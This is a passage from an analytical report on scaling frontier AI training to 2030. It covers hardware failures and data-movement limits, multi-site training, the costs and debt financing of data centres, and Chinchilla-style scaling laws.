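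At that scale, the groups have to depend on one another less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups that train independently and periodically combine their parameters through a central program, so none has to wait for a broken one. The resulting models performed about as well as those from ordinary training, even with continuous simulated failures. Lee and colleagues propose giving several groups overlapping portions of the data, so that if some fail, the rest can supply the missing gradient. In their simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, this took 40–50% less time than duplicating all the work. But it still required two to three times as much computation as a run without failures, a serious drawback for a lab short of chips.

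Better networks can also keep some failures from reaching the training job. OpenAI says one faulty link could crash an entire large synchronous job or stall it for many seconds. It developed a network protocol called MRC with Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. MRC spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and routes around a fault within microseconds, according to The Decoder. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* reports that OpenAI has used it in several very large clusters to train models for ChatGPT and Codex.

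It is hard to say which of these methods works best. *FailBench* (2026) is the first study to compare them directly across different ways of dividing up the work. It runs eight fault-tolerance methods on the same hardware under the same failures.

### Hangs and slow machines

A GPU that stops with an error message is relatively easy to replace. Wan and colleagues logged incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, most of them much smaller than a frontier run. Clear errors usually showed up within about a minute, and engineers needed another two to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine. But 10% of incidents were hangs, in which the job stopped without an error message. The standard software reports a hang only after 30 or 60 minutes, and engineers once spent an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand.

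ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, therefore restarts jobs without first finding the exact cause of a failure. It compares what the program was doing on each machine, removes the whole group of machines that looks suspicious and brings in spares that have already passed their checks. Removing some healthy machines wastes less computing time than leaving thousands of GPUs idle. Engineers caused 17% of the incidents by stopping jobs to change the code or data, so ByteRobust delays many of these changes until a failure forces a restart. With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs made progress up to 97% of the time.

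Some machines keep working but slow down, and in synchronous training all the others must wait for the slowest. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues of clusters with over 10,000 GPUs, in which slow machines affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by 35% on average. Another study, by Lin and colleagues, put the waste at 10% of GPU time and traced most of it to unevenly divided work, which better software can fix. Slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026), long enough to affect hundreds of training steps.

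In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job. At least two of the three had become slow. This suggests that a lab can avoid much of the loss by finding a few bad machines, but operators noticed the slow ones only by comparing the speeds of different jobs. A separate storage problem appeared only when about 60 servers ran together, and not in earlier tests on two to four.

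### Silent data corruption

A faulty chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wear can cause it, as can manufacturing defects that testing missed. One flipped bit may change a number slightly or by a factor of 1,000. Because the chips add their gradients together, one wrong value can spread to every copy of the model.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated it would affect Gemini's training every week or two. In Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. All 37 came from seven servers, but finding the faulty server took between several hours and several days each time. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters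 out of two trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Meta now runs the same training steps on a server several times and looks for results that differ.

To learn how much damage such faults do, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the H100's circuits and reproduced the resulting errors in 7,664 small training runs. Occasional faults did little harm, but more frequent ones made training collapse if they struck certain parts of the chip or certain number formats. The size of the initial error predicts the harm poorly, according to *TrainSDC* (2026), since some large errors fade while others leave lasting damage.

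Labs can defend against this with little extra compute by redoing any training step that produces a suspicious update. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) found that this largely repaired the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Frontier models are about 1,000 times larger. At Meta's rate, a million-GPU cluster would have about 15 such interruptions a day, so labs would have to detect and repair them automatically.

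### Data movement and the latency wall

Moving data between and within chips is a second problem of size, which better repairs don't solve. An H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 3.35×10^12 bytes a second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, the chip has to do about 300 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes n³ operations and moves 3n² bytes, or n/3 operations per byte. Each piece of work therefore needs at least about 900 rows, or the chip spends time waiting for data.

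Total training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute needed for one batch grows only about in proportion to that number. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a lab has to divide each batch among many more chips, so each chip gets a smaller share of the work. The lab can split the data, the layers of the model, the matrices inside each layer or the specialised sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. All four methods require chips to exchange results over networks much slower than their own memory.

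Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, built a simulator that tries the possible combinations of these methods and picks the fastest. For a three-month run on H100s, efficiency fell below 80% of a single chip's once the run reached about 2×10^28 FLOP, or 7×10^28 FLOP for models made of specialised parts. If the largest runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4, they will reach the lower figure in early 2028. The projected 2030 run of 2×10^29 FLOP is 10 times the lower figure.

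Past this point, each chip does less work, but adding more chips still increases the total. In a typical case that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe, 10 times as many chips would do about five times as much work.

Latency, the delay before any data arrives, sets a firmer limit because extra chips can't shorten it. Epoch AI derives the limit in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. By the standard rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, it needs 20N/B updates. For each update, the data passes through all L layers and back again, with two multiplications per layer each way, so there are 4L exchanges that have to happen one after another. If each takes at least d seconds, the whole run takes at least 80 × L × d × N/B seconds. For a run that lasts t seconds, the largest possible model is therefore

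N = (t × B) ÷ (80 × L × d)

With 120 layers, a delay of nine millionths of a second, batches of four million tokens and three months of training, latency would limit a model to nearly 400 trillion parameters, trained with about 2×10^31 FLOP. That is within the range for latency in the 2024 study of scaling to 2030. The calculation assumes that each update takes the minimum time of 4.3 milliseconds, whereas steps in Meta's 98,000-GPU test took about 20 seconds.

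Because training compute grows with N², doubling the batch size raises the wall fourfold. But beyond a critical batch size, a larger batch adds little to the accuracy of each update. Researchers disagree on how fast this critical size grows with the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph made a cautious assumption, while Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Bi and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, measured faster growth. The table shows the efficient limit under different assumptions.

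| Assumption | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2×10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 |
| All H100s linked as fast as those within one server | 4×10^29 |
| Tenfold shorter delays and fast links everywhere | 5×10^31 |
| Batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 3×10^30 |
| Batches grow as Bi and colleagues found | 3×10^33 |

Hardware is moving towards the third row. Nvidia's Blackwell racks link 72 chips at high speed, compared with eight in an H100 server, although delays have improved more slowly than any other measure of chip performance. Batch sizes have grown faster. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with up to 63 million tokens per batch, about 16 times the batch size used in the latency calculation. If other models could use batches that large without loss, the wall would move up about 250-fold. But V3 consists of specialised parts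 that each process only some of the tokens, so the gain for other designs is uncertain.

The limits in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, and the simulator doesn't account for broken chips. The limits also apply only to training in lockstep. Labs now use much of their compute to generate practice answers for reasoning models, which requires far less coordination between chips.

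### Training across several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place can link several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that companies have already trained several frontier models this way. Signals take about 30 times longer to travel between Meta's buildings than within a rack, so Meta kept each group of GPUs inside one building and sent only the gradients between buildings.

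Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger example, with 23 sites near American gas plants that have spare capacity. The sites would be joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre and draw 10 GW in total. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which four trillion are active at a time, using 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes about 4.8 seconds. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to cross the network, and with a fast enough link the sites could exchange all the gradients in about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, training would take less than 5% longer.

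The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. But each site would need its own permits, and the links could fail, so Epoch AI expects companies to first build the largest single campuses they can. Its estimate assumes that the chips within each site work together efficiently, so it doesn't show that the data-movement limits can be overcome.

Training over the ordinary internet is much harder, and such runs are still tiny. A home connection would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in the usual way. A method called DiLoCo cuts the traffic up to 500-fold by letting each participant train alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. But the trained model gets worse as more participants join. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one participant to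 eight wastes about a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, reaching the same result would take six times as much compute.

The largest training runs distributed over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of 2025. Their compute has grown 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips to do this in this decade.

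Splitting training across sites can reduce a model's quality, even at well-equipped institutions. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained with DiLoCo across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6% to the training time, but after the same number of steps the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained at a single site. Frontier labs can avoid most of this drop in quality by paying for dedicated fibre and combining gradients at every step.

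### A tax measured in months

This evidence suggests that engineering problems will slow scaling but not stop it before 2030. The limit that latency sets on the size of a training run is about 100 times larger than the run projected for that year. If effective training time falls from 96% to 80%, as Meta projects for 100,000 GPUs, a lab needs 20% more chips to do the same run. At the historical 2.4-fold yearly growth from more and faster chips, making up the difference would take about two and a half months. If runs also passed the point where data movement halves the chips' productivity, that would add nine or 10 months. It is therefore reasonable to allow for a delay of up to a year by 2030, though larger batches or faster links would shorten it.

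The estimate of lost compute may be too low, because nearly all published logs come from runs that succeeded. ByteDance's 97% is the best result its researchers report, and Meta's 95–97% comes from a job that had already been through several rounds of repairs. Lablup's log is less selective. Its system tried to restart a stopped job automatically on 12 occasions, with up to several attempts each time, and succeeded on only four. An abandoned run also wastes far more than a few minutes per failure. If a lab abandoned one large run in three, each about halfway through, it would use about a quarter more compute per finished model than the log of the successful run shows.

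## Financial accounts: what continued scaling costs and who pays

Servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so every hour that a cluster sits idle is expensive.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a typical AI data centre with 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its November 2025 estimate of the up-front cost was $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing equipment. That $44 billion total works out to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips to cost $47 billion, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

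To compare these sums with revenue, Epoch AI converts them into yearly costs that cover both repayment and the return investors expect. Each dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings, which last longer, adds 13 cents. With running costs, the total is $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage, electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of that, so doubling power prices would add only 7%. The lifespan of the chips matters far more, since the yearly cost is about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

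Cost per gigawatt has changed much less than site size. The IT power of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year, so its cost has roughly doubled each year. At $38–47 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would cost $47–59 billion to build today. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Wisconsin site to cost more than $100 billion when complete. The cost of training the largest models has risen faster, 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

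### What fourfold growth costs

Part of the growth in compute comes from chips that deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI measures this by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar rose 49% a year after inflation, with a range of 36–66%. Older estimates were 30–37%. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

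A lab's gain is probably less than 49%. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, without the margin they add when they rent the chips out. The series also ends before the memory price rises of 2026. Microsoft's $190 billion capital-spending outlook includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, so the same purchases cost about 15% more than they would have. If chip prices rose by that much in a year, a 49% gain would shrink to about 30%. Chip prices may have risen more, since the $190 billion also pays for buildings.

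The growth in spending that a lab needs is the growth in compute divided by the growth in compute per dollar:

| Yearly growth in compute | Spending growth if value improves 1.3-fold | If 1.37-fold | If 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4-fold | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 5-fold | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Fourfold annual growth in compute therefore requires spending to nearly triple every year. The largest cloud companies' data-centre spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, which buys 2.2 to 2.5 times as much new compute each year. That fits the 2.5-fold growth in the computing power of chips sold since 2024.

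The four largest hyperscalers spent $224 billion on capital projects in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). With Oracle added, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had them on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of American GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion, although some of the money goes abroad and some has little to do with AI. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year from 2026, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2030, a fifth of today's GDP. If it grew 2.7-fold a year, enough for compute to grow fourfold a year, it would reach $40 trillion, more than today's GDP.

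The industry is not planning for even 1.7-fold annual growth in spending. Michael Arougheti, who runs the investment firm Ares Management, said in October that companies planned to spend about $5 trillion between then and 2030 (Weinberg, *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*). From 2026's level, that implies spending growth of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year, depending on whether the total includes 2030, and growth in new compute of about 1.6- to 2.1-fold a year. However, plans for distant years tend to be low; OpenAI's, for example, rose by over 40% in five months.

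### Spending overtakes cash flow

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in from customers after paying its running costs. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth curves to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Capital spending was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and free cash flow, the difference between the two, would turn negative.

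Five Big Tech companies spent more on capital projects in the third quarter than they generated in operating cash flow, $230 billion against $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they spent $556.9 billion and took in $542.9 billion over the first nine months of the year. They had not previously spent more than they took in since the data began in 2011. They still had a surplus of about $18 billion in the first half, so the shortfall arose in the third quarter.

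Epoch AI's forecasts for individual companies were less accurate. The trend implied that spending would overtake operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third. Spending had more than doubled in a year instead of growing 70%. Microsoft is the only one of the five whose operating cash flow still exceeds its spending, by $18.6 billion.

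To make up the difference, the companies first cut payments to shareholders. Share buybacks fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion a year later, so there is little left to cut. They also borrowed. The five largest hyperscalers issued $136 billion of debt in 2025, about a third of their capital spending, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017.

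None of the five is close to running out of money. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter, even though its free cash flow over 12 months was minus $42.4 billion (International Business Times, *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*). Companies pay for a data centre up front but spread the cost over its life when they calculate profit. However, the pace of building now depends partly on outside investors, who have begun to object. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, and Alphabet's fell 12.6%.

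### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

Labs have smaller and less predictable incomes than the hyperscalers, so it is less certain that they can pay for continued scaling. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue (a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year) when it announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

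About $34.5 billion is for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the racks if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never grows much faster than the equipment that secures it.

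The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches, with different claims:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repaid | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover up to a reported $29 billion of any losses left on the two A tranches after the racks are sold. It does not have to put up this money now. The B lenders lent without this promise and are repaid after the A lenders. Their extra 2.75 points of interest compensate them for both risks, so Broadcom's support alone is worth less than 2.75 points. If Anthropic repays in equal yearly instalments over five years, a loan at 8.5% costs only about 8% more a year than one at 5.75%.

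A similar arrangement finances the buildings. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion for sites with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and pass them on to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders still charged 7.75% at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, perhaps because construction could run late. Together, the two sets of loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, so outside lenders are financing nearly the full cost of a site.

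Deals like these are why Epoch AI doubts that financing will be the immediate limit. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 GW by the end of 2028, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's later accounts support Epoch's view. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its compute cost $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was mostly an accounting charge for notes whose value rose with the company's.

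But Anthropic was the industry's fastest-growing borrower, and it raised these loans when the market was much more optimistic than it later became.

### The autumn of 2026

CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them to labs, sold bonds in June with a yield of 9.675%. CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reports that by mid-October their price had dropped enough for a new buyer to earn 15%. Some investors called the drop an early sign that credit for AI would become scarcer, while others called it an overreaction. CoreWeave's shares also lost about 42% in a month.

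Paying 15% interest instead of 9.675% raises the annual cost of a chip paid off over five years by only about 14%. An improvement of 49% a year in chips' performance per dollar would offset that in about four months, so higher interest rates alone would barely slow the growth of compute. The larger danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all, or that a company can't service its existing debt. CoreWeave owes about $46.9 billion, and its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, about four times its operating income of $207 million (CoreWeave, 2026).

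CoreWeave's shares jumped nearly 20% on 11 November after strong results. The company had raised prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, which suggests compute was still scarce. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* reports that the company also said it would not fund growth with unsecured bonds at current yields. It can still borrow against customer contracts, and it expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over three months.

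The market for new shares narrowed too. By October, Anthropic's listing was the only technology one left on the autumn calendar, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*. Anthropic sold shares at $83 in November and raised $93.5 billion, a record. The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell about 9% on the second, 20 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. Many other AI companies have postponed their listings to 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). In China, where shares in the AI company Z.AI had dropped more than 85% from their peak, regulators informally told banks to pause new listings, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*.

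These events are weaker evidence of a closed market than they look. Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that investors wanted many times more Anthropic shares than were on sale. OpenAI's delay began before the worst of the sell-off. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had already called a listing "ill-advised" in September, while industry leaders were calling for a slowdown in AI development.

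OpenAI's accounts are more worrying. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in about $10 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but OpenAI would probably struggle to carry out its plans if revenue stayed flat for a year.

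### What happens if one of them stops paying

Supplier guarantees make loans cheaper, but they also spread one company's financial trouble to others. If Anthropic stopped paying while its lease company still owed $25 billion on the A tranches, and the racks sold for half that, Broadcom would have to pay the remaining $12.5 billion and the B lenders would get nothing. Broadcom would lose one of its largest TPU customers at the same time. The racks would probably sell badly, because whatever made Anthropic fail would also have reduced other companies' demand for chips.

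Google and Amazon are exposed in several ways, because they own part of Anthropic, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Google also guarantees Fluidstack's rent. Nvidia helps to finance some of the companies that buy its chips. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, this added to the sell-off, partly because investors worried about whether Nvidia would continue that financing.

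Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up roughly $800 billion of compute contracts in the company's prospectus, most of them running into the 2030s. The five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic can't cancel its leases with Broadcom or its minimum purchases from Google and Amazon unless the supplier breaks the contract. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave much more easily.

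Anthropic's one large way out of its commitments is to end its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which it can do on 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceXAI would then have to find another tenant for capacity that brings in about $3.1 billion a month. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale, enough to pay for about 15 months of those five contracts with no revenue.

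### Is it a bubble?

AI investment is a bubble if its prices depend on earnings that will never arrive. For data centres, that depends largely on how long chips keep earning revenue. The short seller Jim Chanos, who profits when shares fall, calculated that CoreWeave's annualised revenue was $9.2 million per megawatt in use and had been falling. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of owning a megawatt at $8.5 million a year. On those figures CoreWeave barely covers its costs, and its higher interest rates would make it do worse than the hyperscaler in the model. The annual cost drops to $7 million if chips last seven years, which would make the business sound, but rises to $13 million if they last three, and CoreWeave would then lose money on every site. CoreWeave's price rises are evidence for the longer life, because customers who pay more for compute are less likely to abandon older chips.

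The large cloud companies look healthier. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Together, their annualised revenue is about $114 billion higher than a year earlier. By the same model, the $413 billion that the four largest hyperscalers spent in 2025 has to bring in about $92 billion a year. Google and Amazon alone have already added more than that, though not all of the spending or new revenue is related to AI. Spending in 2026 will have to bring in roughly another $175 billion a year.

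Some of that cloud revenue comes from the labs, which pay partly with investors' money. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue still to come, but collecting it depends on its customers being able to pay. The labs' sales to their own customers are better evidence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its users, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and reseller fees, it kept 66 cents. At least 66% of its compute spending went on research, training and internal use.

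A lab with those margins could stop training larger models and make a lot of money for as long as its models stayed competitive. This makes an industry-wide collapse less likely, but it also means a lab would cut research compute first if investors lost patience. A financial squeeze could therefore slow the largest training runs while the number of chips serving users kept growing.

### How fast revenue has to grow

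One larger training run is affordable. A run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, over the same number of days, would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. These would draw 2.1 GW with equipment like that of Colossus 2, and using them for three months would cost about $4.5 billion, less than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. But someone has to build the $80–100 billion site first, and will do so only if a lab commits to renting it for years.

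Buying ten times as much compute for the whole company, including experiments and users, costs much more. The table starts from OpenAI's $50 billion and assumes that compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and that spending on compute stays a constant share of revenue.

| Time to tenfold more compute | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly revenue growth needed | Revenue at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
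| 20 months | 4-fold | 2.7-fold | $260 billion |
| 2.5 years | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | $180 billion |
| 3.3 years | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | $130 billion |

These figures are minimums for OpenAI, because it is already losing money. If its other costs grew in step with compute, its revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year, instead of 1.7-fold, for it to break even at the end of the 2.5 years. Its revenue grew faster than that over the year to the third quarter, but much more slowly in the two months afterwards.

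Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than any row of the table requires. It reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, a pace that would multiply it 4.4 times in a year. But compute spending grew even faster, to nearly $10 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and some of the new capacity may not have been generating revenue yet. Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives ahead of the revenue.

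Anthropic's valuation implies how much revenue investors expect. When the company was worth $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) calculated that it would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40–50%, to justify that price. Scaling this to its $1.6 trillion market value on 20 November gives roughly $570–750 billion. To get there, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year from its third-quarter pace, or somewhat less if its margins stay above those PitchBook assumed. That would pay for compute growth of about 2.3- to 2.8-fold a year, well short of fourfold.

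## Scaling experiments: how much capability extra compute buys

A lab with the chips, power and money to train a larger model still has to judge whether the model will be worth its cost. It can't repeat the largest runs to find out, so researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to the size they have in mind.

### Fitting a curve to 400 small models

In the best-known experiment of this kind, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the loss of each (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%.

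The team then fitted a formula that gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. The fitting software starts from 4,500 guesses at the five constants, adjusts each guess until the formula matches the recorded losses as closely as possible, and keeps the best. The result was E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

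Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. DeepMind's experiments indicated that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that existing models were much too large for the data they were trained on. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every kind of test, so the prediction held well beyond the scale of the small runs it was based on.

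### What tenfold more compute removes

With the best split, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), where C is training compute. Both penalties then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With DeepMind's values for α and β, the exponent is −0.155. Since 10^(−0.155) is 0.70, ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the reducible loss. The table starts from Chinchilla's compute budget and gives the best model for each budget.

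| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9×10^23 | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.224 | 1.918 |
| 5.9×10^24 | 116 billion | 8.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.850 |
| 5.9×10^25 | 330 billion | 29 trillion | 0.110 | 1.803 |
| 5.9×10^26 | 950 billion | 100 trillion | 0.077 | 1.770 |

Halving the reducible loss takes 88 times as much compute. An increase of that size takes 3.1 years if compute grows 4.2-fold a year, or 4.9 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

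These constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that DeepMind's software had stopped before reaching the best fit. In their fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the reducible loss. Their fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's constants imply about 70, so the token column above is probably too high. The exponents from another refit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), imply a 37% reduction in reducible loss.

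The gap between the 30% and 37% estimates widens the further they are extrapolated. The 37% estimate was fitted only to runs below 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 took about 500,000 times as much. Over that range, the 30% estimate leaves 13% of the reducible loss and the 37% estimate leaves 7%. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Changing the formula helps only in part. On one large set of runs, the law proposed in *Skaling* (2026) had a third of the Chinchilla formula's error for models larger than those in the fit, but it was hardly better at the points furthest from the data.

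Labs also depart from the best split on purpose. The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of serving the model to users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule specifies, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter

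The first tenfold step in the table lowers total loss by only 3.5%, but loss is an average per token, so small differences compound over a text. A model whose loss is 0.067 lower gives a typical 1,000-token document a probability about 10^29 (e^67) times higher. Most tokens are either easy for any model or impossible to predict, so the improvement comes mainly from the few that depend on knowledge or reasoning, such as the result of a calculation.

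Long tasks magnify such gains. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 50-step task without error 36% of the time. At 99%, it finishes 61% of the time.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, links the abilities of the company's models to their losses. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. On a held-out sample of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. These losses aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, which are higher because general text is harder to predict than code.

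Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the article's author, acknowledges that nobody had forecast which ability would appear at which loss. He expects another set of new abilities at a loss of 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A lab can therefore use a scaling law to predict roughly what loss its next model will have, but not what the model will be able to do.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the runs of 2026

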